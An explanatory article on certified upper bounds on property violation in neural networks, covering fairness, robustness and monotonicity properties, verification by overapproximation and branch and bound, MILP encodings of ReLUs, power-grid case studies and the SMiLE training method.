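# Certified upper bounds on property violation in trained neural networks

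## What do property, violation and certified bound mean for a neural network?

A certified upper bound on property violation is a number that limits how badly a trained neural network can break a stated rule. The bound holds for every input in a stated domain, including untested ones, because it is proved mathematically. If the bound is zero, the network obeys the rule everywhere in that domain. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses the phrase for a value that its training method returns with the trained network.

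Developers usually accept a network once it predicts well enough on test data held back from training. The statistical argument for this practice assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test data. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) argue that such a test is too weak where safety is critical. For example, an employer who screens applicants with a network may need to know that race never changes any applicant's score by more than a small amount, which average accuracy does not measure.

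### The network as a function

We write the network as f(x; θ), or f(x) for short, where x is a list of numbers that describe one case (its features) and θ is the weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. The network is arranged in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from such units is called a ReLU network. The network's output may be a single number, such as a predicted price, or one score per class (a logit), in which case the prediction is the class with the highest score.

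*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden values, a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2). It computes two class scores from the hidden values, o0 = a + b + 0.5 and o1 = 2a − b − 1. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the hidden values are 0.7 and 0, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and the network predicts class 0. We use this network again below to show how a correct proof can still give a loose bound.

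### Properties: if Q, then R

In this literature a property is a rule with a fixed shape:

> for all x1, …, xk in X: if Q(x1, …, xk), then R(f(x1), …, f(xk))

X is the input domain, often a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The rule applies only to inputs that satisfy condition Q, and it requires their outputs to satisfy condition R. Singh and colleagues call Q the precondition and R the postcondition.

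Many everyday requirements have this form, and Francobaldi (2026) collects examples in *SMILE*, the doctoral thesis on the method. A safety property for a flight controller might require it to steer left whenever an intruding plane approaches from the right. For a model that estimates how long a machine will keep working, monotonicity means that the estimate should not go up as the machine ages. Individual fairness means that two equally qualified job applicants should get similar scores whatever their race. Robustness means that a small change in the input, such as a little noise on a photograph of a traffic sign, should produce only a small change in the output.

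The safety rule can be checked on a single run of the network, which makes it a trace property (k = 1). Fairness, monotonicity and robustness across the whole domain are relational properties, meaning that they compare two or more runs. For example, judging whether a score of 0.7 for one applicant is fair requires comparing it with another applicant's score. Relational properties take more computation to check because the search has to cover pairs of inputs. The usual method is to place two copies of the same network side by side and treat them as one larger network.

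Properties can also be local or global. A local property applies around a particular data point. For example, it may require every image within a distance δ of a training image x0 to get the same label as x0. A global property covers the whole domain, including regions without data. Global guarantees are stronger, but they are not always available or even sensible. Singh and colleagues note that global rules are hard to formulate for images and text, where a single pixel or number has no clear meaning. Francobaldi adds a logical obstacle for classifiers, which is that an input close enough to the boundary between two classes changes label under a tiny perturbation. On a continuous input space, no classifier can keep its label constant around every input unless it gives all inputs the same label. A global robustness rule can avoid this problem by limiting how much the score changes while still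 allowing the label to change, as SMiLE does.

Some important requirements do not fit this form. Demographic parity compares rates of favourable decisions between groups across a whole population of inputs, so it cannot be expressed as a condition on a fixed number of runs. Francobaldi also excludes privacy, explainability and physical laws written as differential equations.

### Measuring a violation

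Q and R are yes-or-no conditions. A bound needs a quantity, and for relational properties Francobaldi and colleagues get one by restricting attention to networks with a single real-valued output and to rules about differences. If x' − x'' lies within given limits, feature by feature, then the outputs must satisfy

> ε_low ≤ f(x') − f(x'') ≤ ε_high

The violation of a pair that meets the input condition is the amount by which the output difference leaves this interval:

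> violation = max(0, f(x') − f(x'') − ε_high, ε_low − f(x') + f(x''))

The second entry is positive when the difference is too large and the third when it is too small. They cannot both be positive, since ε_low is never above ε_high. If the difference lies inside the interval, the violation is zero.

Different limits give the familiar properties. For fairness, the sensitive features in the table are the protected ones, such as race. For monotonicity, they are the ones that should push the output in a single direction. M is a number so large that the limit has no effect.

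| Property | x' − x'', sensitive features | x' − x'', other features | f(x') − f(x'') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | −δ to δ | −δ to δ | −ε to ε |
| Individual fairness | −M to M | 0 | −ε to ε |
| Monotonicity, increasing | −M to 0 | 0 | −M to 0 |
| Monotonicity, decreasing | −M to 0 | 0 | 0 to M |

Suppose a fairness rule sets ε = 0.2, and two applicants who differ only in race score 0.9 and 0.4. The gap is 0.5, so the violation is 0.3. For the ageing machine, let x' be an earlier reading and x'' a later one that differs only in age. If the network predicts 100 remaining hours at x' and 120 at x'', the first prediction minus the second is −20. It must be at least 0, so the violation is 20.

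A violation is measured in the units of the network's output, so a violation of 0.3 on one model's score can't be compared directly with 0.3 on another's. The largest violation shows how far a network breaks the rule but not how often. A network that breaks it by 0.3 on one pair has the same largest violation as a network that does so on half of all pairs.

### The worst case, from below and from above

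The quantity of interest is the worst-case violation V*, the largest violation over all inputs (or pairs of inputs) in the domain. Its value is usually unknown.

Testing gives a lower bound on V*. It runs the network on many inputs, or uses an attack, an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the rule fails, and records the largest violation it finds, called the found violation L. Since this violation occurs on the real network, L can never exceed V*. Any allowed input or pair with a positive violation is a counterexample, which proves the property false, but L = 0 does not prove it true. Dvijotham and colleagues warn that the violation an attack finds may be far from the worst case, so a network can look robust until a stronger attack is tried. Random sampling can also miss the worst case, and *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) sets sampling estimates aside because they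 give no rigorous guarantee.

A certified bound U approaches V* from the other side. It is any number that someone has proved to be at least V*, and in SMiLE it carries the name ViolBound. Together the three numbers satisfy

> L ≤ V* ≤ U

Certified satisfaction means that U = 0, which proves that the property holds for all allowed inputs, whereas empirical satisfaction means only that L = 0 on the inputs tested.

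Proving a property doesn't require the exact value of V*, which can take a lot of computation to find. Dvijotham and colleagues recast verification as a search for the largest violation, then looked only for an upper bound on it. In their version, the largest violation can be negative, which means the network satisfies the property with room to spare. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses the same shortcut, since an upper bound of 0 on the largest violation is enough to prove the property.

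### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and passes that input through. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. If we fix which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear function, whose largest violation of a linear rule is easy to compute. But n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

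Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so checking every combination of neuron modes could involve 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. They still proved several properties of these networks, for example that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The solver splits a neuron into its two modes only when necessary, and it can often ignore most of the neurons. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

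*Verification of deep probabilistic models* cites a result by Weng and colleagues that even an approximate check is NP-hard. So a method that is fast on every large network cannot also guarantee that U is always close to V*.

A verifier, a program that checks properties, is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify every property that is true. An exact search over all the modes is both, given unlimited time. An attack is not sound if someone treats its failure to find a counterexample as a certificate. Fast, sound verifiers give up completeness by using overapproximation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a simpler set that contains all of them. If everything in the larger set satisfies the property, so does the network.

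Suppose each input to the small network from Singh and colleagues can vary by up to 0.3 around (0.3, 0.4), so that x1 runs from 0 to 0.6 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.7, and the property requires o0 to be at least as high as o1. The overapproximation that needs the least computation tracks one interval per neuron. The hidden value a then lies between 0.1 and 1.3, and b between 0 and 0.5, so o0 lies between 0.6 and 2.3, and o1 between −1.3 and 1.6. On these intervals alone, o1 might exceed o0 by as much as 1.6 − 0.6, which gives a certified bound of U = 1.0.

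That bound is correct but almost useless, because the real network never breaks the rule. Subtracting the scores before bounding them gives o0 − o1 = 1.5 − a + 2b. Since a is at most 1.3 and b is never negative, the difference is at least 0.2, and V* is 0. The interval calculation gave a loose bound because it paired the lowest o0, which needs a = 0.1, with the highest o1, which needs a = 1.3, and no single input produces both. A violation that appears in the overapproximation but not in the network is called a false counterexample. Singh and colleagues then repeat the analysis with zonotopes, shapes that represent how the neurons depend on one another, and prove that o0 exceeds o1 by at least 0.11. The bound falls from 1.0 to 0 with no change to the network or the rule. A positive U may therefore reflect a real fault or only a loose calculation.

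Dvijotham and colleagues overapproximate differently. They write the network as a list of equations, one set per layer, then relax the problem by dropping the equations and adding each one's mismatch, times a chosen multiplier, to the objective. A real run of the network satisfies every equation, so the added terms are zero and its objective value is unchanged. The relaxed maximum therefore cannot fall below the true one, whatever the multipliers. Better multipliers give a tighter upper bound, and the calculation can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. They describe the method as "sound but incomplete".

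Training a network to obey a property is even harder, because each candidate set of weights poses its own verification problem. Francobaldi cites a proof that, for robustness around even a single example, this task is in a complexity class that most theorists believe is strictly above NP.

Researchers took up these problems roughly in order of difficulty. Work such as *Reluplex* checked networks after training. By 2018, *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* and related projects had moved the verifier into the training loop to make the weights easier to certify. SMiLE takes this second approach, and its training procedure returns the certified bound along with the weights.

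## Why does a bound of zero guarantee the property, and what does a larger bound show?

A violation is never negative, so the worst-case violation V* can't be negative either, and a certified bound U is at least V*. If U = 0, then

> 0 ≤ V* ≤ U = 0

and V* must be exactly 0. No input has a violation above V*, so every input in the domain obeys the rule. The argument needs no assumption about the training data or the size of the network. It does need the proof behind U to be correct, and rounding errors in the solver can spoil that.

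A found violation of L = 0, by contrast, shows only that V* is at least 0, which is true of every network.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| U = 0 | The property holds on the whole domain |
| L > 0 | The property is false, and V* is at least L |
| L = 0 and U > 0 | Undecided: V* lies between 0 and U |

### A violation that tests miss

Consider a network with one input and three ReLU neurons:

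> s(x) = 10 · [ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)]

The property is that s(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Up to x = 0.50, all three neurons are inactive and the output is 0. The first neuron then activates, and the output rises to 0.1 at x = 0.51. There the second neuron activates and brings the output back to 0 at x = 0.52, after which the third neuron keeps it at 0. The property is therefore false, with V* = 0.1, and 2% of the domain violates it.

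A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets an output of 0 every time. A random test misses the spike with probability 0.98, so 100 independent random tests all miss it with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. It takes 228 tests to bring that chance below 1%. If the spike were a tenth as wide, 100 tests would all miss it about 82% of the time. An attack that follows the slope of the output can't find the spike from outside it, because the slope there is zero.

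*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in networks that mark out safe states for a robot. Gradient-based attacks explore only a small neighbourhood, so they may report no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere. The training program then calls an exact verifier, which takes much longer and finds the violation that the attack missed.

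The interval method from the earlier example also gives a very loose bound here. It bounds each neuron separately, so the first ReLU term can be as high as 0.50, the second as low as 0 and the third as high as 0.48. The resulting bound is U = 10 × (0.50 + 0.48) = 9.8, which is 98 times V*. If we split the domain at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the network is linear on each piece, and checking the endpoints gives U = 0.1. If we subtract 0.1 from the network's output, the new network satisfies the property everywhere, but bounding its neurons separately still gives U = 9.7. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the usual remedy for such a false counterexample is to split the problem, because the approximation is more precise on the smaller parts.

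A bound of zero doesn't show how close the network comes to breaking the rule, because the violation is zero whenever the rule holds. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that keeps this information by computing lower and upper bounds on the worst-case output itself. The safety margin is the distance from that output to the point of failure. For example, if we subtract 0.2 from s(x) instead of 0.1, the output never rises above −0.1, and the margin is 0.1.

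### A positive bound as a weaker guarantee

A positive U still proves something. If no violation is larger than U, then every allowed pair satisfies

> ε_low − U ≤ f(x') − f(x'') ≤ ε_high + U

A bound of U proves the original property with its output limits loosened by U. For increasing monotonicity, the rule f(x') ≤ f(x'') becomes f(x') ≤ f(x'') + U. The output may fall as the feature rises, but by at most U, however far apart the two inputs are. For a fairness rule with ε = 0.2, a bound of U = 0.05 fully proves fairness at ε = 0.25. Francobaldi and colleagues call a positive ViolBound a form of "partial certification".

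Developers can plan for this by training against a stricter rule than the one they need. If they train for ε = 0.15 and finish with U = 0.05, they have proved that the rule holds for ε = 0.2. But a large enough bound guarantees nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.2 with U = 0.8 only proves that no two scores differ by more than 1, which is true of any network with that range.

### Worst-case violations in power grids

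Engineers who study power grids report bounds of this kind. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading generators or lines. A neural network can predict these settings much faster than a conventional solver, but its predictions may break the limits. Because a small excess may be acceptable, one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires deciding whether the worst-case violations stay within a tolerance, which means checking a loosened property.

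Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed worst cases for a linear version of the problem called DC optimal power flow. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect). Each demand could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they drew 100,000 demand patterns and used 80% of them to train five networks, each with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They wrote each trained network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used a solver to maximise the violation.

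The table gives their results in megawatts for four of the grids, averaged over the five networks. "Found" is the largest violation on any training or test sample.

| Grid | Generators: test average | Generators: found | Generators: certified | Lines: test average | Lines: found | Lines: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
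| 118 buses | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was almost 33 times the largest one in the data, and the worst generator violation was 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the certified line violation was zero.

The solver finished all of these searches, so it also returned a demand pattern that produces each worst case. These violations occur on the real networks, which is firm evidence that 100,000 samples can badly understate V*. The figures are less secure as upper bounds. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed a neuron as always active or always inactive if its state never changed across their data, and they fixed more than half of the neurons this way. The program then excludes any input that would change a fixed neuron's state. The values,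 including the zero, are strict upper bounds only if no input in the domain would do so, which sampled data cannot prove.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range. For three grids, the team checked the same networks on a narrower range, cutting 8 percentage points from each end. Every worst case fell below 20% of its original value. The team therefore recommends training a network on a wider range than the one in which operators will use it.

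Later work tried to lower the worst case during training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, built the physical equations into the training and reported smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, addressed the full nonlinear problem on grids of up to 793 buses. One of their designs predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates all other quantities from those voltages. They trained one version of this design with ordinary penalties for violations on the training data, and another with an added penalty on certified bounds.

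A search measured the result by repeatedly loosening or tightening a limit and using a verifier to check whether the network could exceed it. Each time the verifier proves that it cannot, U drops to that limit. If the verifier runs out of time, the search tries a looser limit and leaves U unchanged, so U remains valid but may be far too high. The table shows violations of the generators' active power limits for the voltage design, in per unit (multiples of a reference value).

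| Grid | Ordinary training: test maximum | Ordinary training: certified | Bound penalty: test maximum | Bound penalty: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820.0 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Training with the bound penalty clearly gave a much stronger guarantee. Giraud and colleagues describe this as a large reduction in worst-case violations, but V* may not have fallen at all. The bounds prove that one network has a smaller worst case than another only if its upper bound U is below the other's lower bound L. On the 793-bus grid, V* lies between 0.75 and 3,820 after ordinary training, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with the bound penalty. These ranges overlap, as they do on the other three grids. The team attributes the huge bounds for ordinary training mainly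 to time limits and loose approximations.

The certified bound fell from 10.96 to 0.00 for line flows on the 57-bus grid, and from 53.0 to 0.35 per unit for voltages on the 793-bus grid. The team says 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

### What a bound of zero leaves open

A network can satisfy a property perfectly and still be useless, so accuracy needs a separate test. For example, a network that returns the same number for every input meets every fairness, robustness and monotonicity rule in the form used here, because all its output differences are zero.

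The guarantee also applies only to inputs within the stated domain. Venzke and colleagues left out demand above 100% because the power flow problem often has no solution there, and operators would have to cut off some customers. A bound of zero on their domain would not cover such an emergency.

The property may also fail to capture what its author meant. For example, a hiring network that ignores race entirely has zero violation of a property that compares applicants who differ only in race, but it may still mark down everyone from a postcode where most residents belong to one racial group. A mistake in condition Q can also mean that no allowed input meets it, so nothing can violate the property and any network passes.

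Sometimes the rule is right but applies to a prediction instead of the physical world. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for inputs where a network predicts a value within a grid limit but the true power flow solution breaks that limit by a chosen margin. These inputs would satisfy a property certified only on the network's output. Clement and colleagues have a similar problem because their verifier checks a neural approximation of how the robot moves. Their safety theorem applies to the robot only under the assumption that the approximation is exact throughout the certified region.

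### Size and frequency

U limits how large a violation can be, but not how often violations occur. The spike network breaks its rule by up to 0.1 on 2% of inputs. A network that always returns 0.001 breaks the same rule on every input, but only by 0.001. The second network's largest violation is smaller, but it is still the worse network if frequent small errors do more harm than rare large ones.

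Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure how often a network violates a property by its violation rate, the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs that meet condition Q. They point out that this rate can rank two networks that both fail, which a yes-or-no verifier cannot do. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violating inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. Once every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, it adds up the unsafe pieces. In their small example with two input variables, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

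The grid has to be fine enough to measure the violation rate accurately. With steps of 0.01, only one of 101 points lands inside the spike of s(x), so the measured rate is about 1% instead of 2%. With steps of 0.02, it is zero. Marzari and colleagues answer that the grid can be as fine as the computer's number format. On a continuous domain the problem disappears, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. If the spike network violates the property at one input, it also violates it at nearby inputs, so the violating share is zero exactly when V* is zero.

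Counting violations is harder than verification. Marzari and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the counting class #P. *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2024) reports that exact counting can become unmanageable with only five inputs, and that sampling takes far less time but can miss very small violation rates. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe, a tool that overapproximates the unsafe region and returns its size. This gives an upper bound on how often violations occur, just as U gives an upper bound on how large they are.

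A violation rate treats all inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. For example, Giraud and colleagues generated test data in which demands tend to rise and fall together, but their certified bounds also cover patterns with some demands at their highest and others at their lowest, so the worst case may be a pattern that almost never occurs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reviews methods that instead bound the probability of a violation when inputs follow a known distribution. One of them repeatedly subdivides the domain to tighten its bounds, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

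Clement and colleagues locate violations using many randomised decision trees, which mark out regions that cover a chosen share of the violating inputs, such as 95%, with a stated level of confidence. They then retrain the network on counterexamples drawn from these regions. Because violations may remain outside the regions, they accept the network only after an exact verifier proves that none exist.

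## How does a search for counterexamples produce an upper bound?

A counterexample gives a lower bound on the worst-case violation V*, since there may be a larger violation elsewhere. To get an upper bound, the search also proves an upper bound on the violation in each region of the domain. The largest of these bounds among the regions still open limits every violation that the search has not ruled out.

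Optimisation researchers call the largest violation found so far the incumbent, and the proved upper bound on all violations the dual bound. During the search, the incumbent can only rise and the dual bound can only fall, and V* always lies between them. A certified bound U is the dual bound when the search stops.

### Branch and bound

The standard method for such a search is branch and bound, which dates from 1960. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier network verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of it. They write the search as a minimisation. If we reverse the signs so that it maximises the violation, it runs as follows:

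1. Run the network on one or more inputs and record the largest violation as the incumbent.
2. Replace the network with an overapproximation and compute the largest violation that it allows. This is the ceiling for the whole domain.
3. Split the domain into parts, then test inputs and compute a ceiling on each part.
4. Discard every part whose ceiling is no higher than the incumbent, since it can't contain anything worse.
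5. Take the highest ceiling among the remaining parts as the dual bound. If it is close enough to the incumbent, stop. Otherwise, split another part.

The dual bound is valid after every round because the parts together cover the domain. Every input is either in a discarded part, where the violation is at most the incumbent, or in an open part, where it is at most that part's ceiling. If no open parts remain, the incumbent equals V*. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) adds that a part's bound is always at least as tight as the bound on the larger part it came from, so more splitting never loosens the dual bound.

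When the only question is whether the property holds, setting the incumbent to 0 at the start can shorten the search, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. The search then discards every part that cannot contain a violation and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

### A network with two neurons

Consider the network

> f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

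The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the property is f(x) ≤ 0.8, so that V* = 0.2. If the search first tests x = 0.9, the output is 0.9 and the incumbent is 0.1.

We can compute a first ceiling by bounding each neuron with its own interval. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so f is at most 2 − 0 = 2. The ceiling is therefore 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, six times the true value.

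We split the domain at x = 1 and test that point, which raises the incumbent to 0.2. On [0, 1], the first neuron is at most 1 and the second is 0, so the ceiling is 0.2 and we can discard this part. On [1, 2], the first neuron can reach 2 and the second can be 0, so the ceiling stays at 1.2. As in the earlier interval examples, this calculation combines values from different inputs, taking the first neuron's value at x = 2 and the second's at x = 1.

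Smaller cells reduce this error. On any cell of width w that lies between 1 and 2, the intervals give f ≤ 1 + w, so the ceiling is 0.2 + w.

| Open parts | Incumbent | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| [1, 2] | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 cells of width 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 cells of width 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 8 cells of width 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.325 |

The incumbent is already exact in the second row, and the rest of the search only proves that no worse violation exists.

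The same cells give a different result for the property f(x) ≤ 1.1, which holds with 0.1 to spare. The first interval bound on its violation is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. With [1, 2] cut into ten cells, the intervals prove f ≤ 1.1 on every cell, so the bound falls to 0. Nine cells would leave a bound of about 0.011.

The property f(x) ≤ 1 also holds, but with no margin. Here the interval bound equals the cell width, so it shrinks with every split but never reaches 0.

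| Cells on [1, 2] | f ≤ 0.8 | f ≤ 1 | f ≤ 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| True value V* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

On [1, 2], linear bounds, which express each neuron's limits as a formula in x, prove f ≤ 1 without further splitting. Both neurons are active there, so their outputs are exactly x and x − 1, and the difference is x − (x − 1) = 1. The violation is therefore 0 on the whole part.

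Better bounds matter more when the network has many inputs. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, and a relational property doubles the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues therefore also tried splitting on neurons instead of inputs, as Reluplex does, with one part for each of a neuron's two modes. In some of their tests, their improved methods were almost a hundred times faster than the previous best method.

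### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

SMiLE leaves branch and bound to Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. Such a solver needs linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear. The usual translation adds a binary variable δ that records whether the neuron is active. If s is the neuron's input, z is its output, and s is known to lie between l and u, the constraints are

> z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s
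>
> z ≤ u · δ
>
> z ≤ s − l · (1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the second line forces z to 0, and z ≥ s then requires s to be 0 or less. When δ = 1, the third line becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s gives z = s. In each case, u and −l are large enough that the other upper limit on z has no effect. They are called big-M constants because any large enough number M would work. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that these constraints describe the ReLU exactly if l and u are correct.

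Not every neuron needs a binary variable. As *SART* (2026) explains, one that is always active or always inactive is already linear. Only a neuron whose input range includes both signs needs δ. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is just x. The second has l = −1 and u = 1. For the property f(x) ≤ 0.8, the whole problem becomes

> maximise x − z − 0.8, where 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, z ≥ 0, z ≥ x − 1, z ≤ δ, z ≤ x − δ, and δ is 0 or 1

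To compute an upper bound, the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program, which has only linear constraints and no whole-number variables and is much easier to solve. Gokavarapu shows that the relaxed constraints allow exactly the points in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes such linear programs as a typical bounding method in branch and bound.

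On the two-neuron network, the linear program gives the exact answer of 0.2 without splitting. Making f large requires making z small, and the relaxation keeps both lower bounds on z, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x − 1.

Bunel and colleagues use an example in which two neurons limit each other. Two inputs run from −2 to 2, the output is y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the task is to prove that y is always above −5. Each neuron can reach 4, so bounding each with a separate interval only shows that y ≥ −8. With s = x1 + x2, the top edges of the two triangles are (s + 4)/2 and (−s + 4)/2. These add up to 4 for every s, so y ≥ −4 and the property holds.

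### When relaxation is not enough

The spike network from the previous section does need splitting. Its three neurons activate at x = 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and it breaks the rule s(x) ≤ 0 by at most 0.1. The linear program gives an upper bound of 4.998, which is about half the interval bound of 9.8 but still about 50 times the true maximum. The excess comes from the first and third neurons, whose triangles allow outputs of about 0.25 each at x = 0.51, where the true values are 0.01 and 0.

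Splitting on the middle neuron gives one part with x ≤ 0.51 and another with x ≥ 0.51. In the first part, the input to the first neuron has an upper limit of 0.01 instead of 0.5, so its triangle is very thin, and the third neuron is always inactive. The ceiling falls to 0.1. The second part gives the same result, so one split finds the exact worst case. The improvement depends on recomputing l and u after the split, because with the old values the ceiling on the first part would still be 4.998.

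The choice of constants also affects the first ceiling. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), some encodings use a single constant for each neuron, M = max(−l, u), instead of separate l and u, which makes the bounds slightly worse. On the spike network, this raises the first ceiling from 4.998 to 5.1. If we used M = 10 for every neuron to be safe, the ceiling would be 100. All these encodings describe the same network once every δ is 0 or 1, but a looser one requires more splitting.

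Constants that are too small are worse, because they remove real inputs from the problem. Suppose we set u = 0.5 for the second neuron of f, whose input reaches 1. The constraints then require x − 1 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, so the solver never considers any x above 1.5 and would miss a violation there. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) therefore recommends making the constants as small as possible without excluding any real inputs.

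### SMiLE's generator

SMiLE's generator searches for counterexamples, which are pairs of inputs, x' and x'', whose outputs differ by too much or too little. Searching the full network would take too long, so the generator leaves out the large backbone, which turns an input into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Two small auxiliary models, h_low and h_high, bound each number in the embedding from below and above, and a linear function g turns the embedding into the output.

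The generator may choose any embedding within these limits, whether or not the backbone would produce it. It has to solve the following problem, in which z' and z'' are the embeddings and y' and y'' are the outputs:

> maximise γ, where
>
> x' and x'' are in the domain, and x' − x'' is within the property's input limits
>
> h_low(x') ≤ z' ≤ h_high(x') and h_low(x'') ≤ z'' ≤ h_high(x'')
>
> y' = g(z') and y'' = g(z'')
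>
> γ ≤ y' − y'' − ε_high + M · b
>
> γ ≤ ε_low − y' + y'' + M · (1 − b)
>
> b is 0 or 1, and γ > 0

The variable γ is the size of the violation, and b selects which output limit the pair breaks. When b = 0, γ can be at most the amount by which the difference exceeds ε_high, and the large constant M switches off the other constraint. When b = 1, γ measures how far the difference falls below ε_low. Without b, a pair would have to break both limits at once, which is impossible, so the solver would find no violation for any network.

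M has to be large enough here too. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the property allows them to differ by at most 0.2, the largest possible violation is 0.8, and M must be at least 2 for the program to allow it. With M = 1, the program's maximum could never exceed 0.3.

The embedding limits need a few more binary variables. Training can push h_low above h_high, leaving no value between them. The SMiLE network then uses h_low, and the program reproduces this choice with one binary variable per embedding number. In the robustness experiment by Francobaldi and colleagues, the backbone has six convolutional layers, but the auxiliary models are linear and the embedding has eight numbers. By our count, the generator needs only 17 binary variables: eight for each of the two inputs, plus b.

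When the search leaves out the backbone, its incumbent may not be a real counterexample. Suppose the output equals a single embedding number, which can lie between 0.5 and 0.8 for x' and between 0.3 and 0.6 for x''. If outputs may differ by at most 0.2, the generator can choose 0.8 and 0.3 and report a violation of 0.3. But the backbone may produce 0.6 and 0.5, which satisfy the rule. The pair is then a false counterexample, and its γ is not a lower bound on V*. To find a real violation L, we would have to run the full network on x' and x''. The dual bound remains valid because the real embeddings are always among those the generator can choose.

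Requiring γ > 0 lets the solver report that there are no violations. Without this requirement, a pair that obeys the rule would also be a valid solution, with γ at or below zero, so the solver would always return something. With it, only a violation counts as a solution. If the limits on the embeddings allow none, the solver reports the problem as infeasible, and SMiLE sets ViolBound to 0. Starting the incumbent at 0 has the same effect, because the solver can then discard any part whose ceiling is not positive. In practice, solvers work with small numerical tolerances, so "above 0" needs some care.

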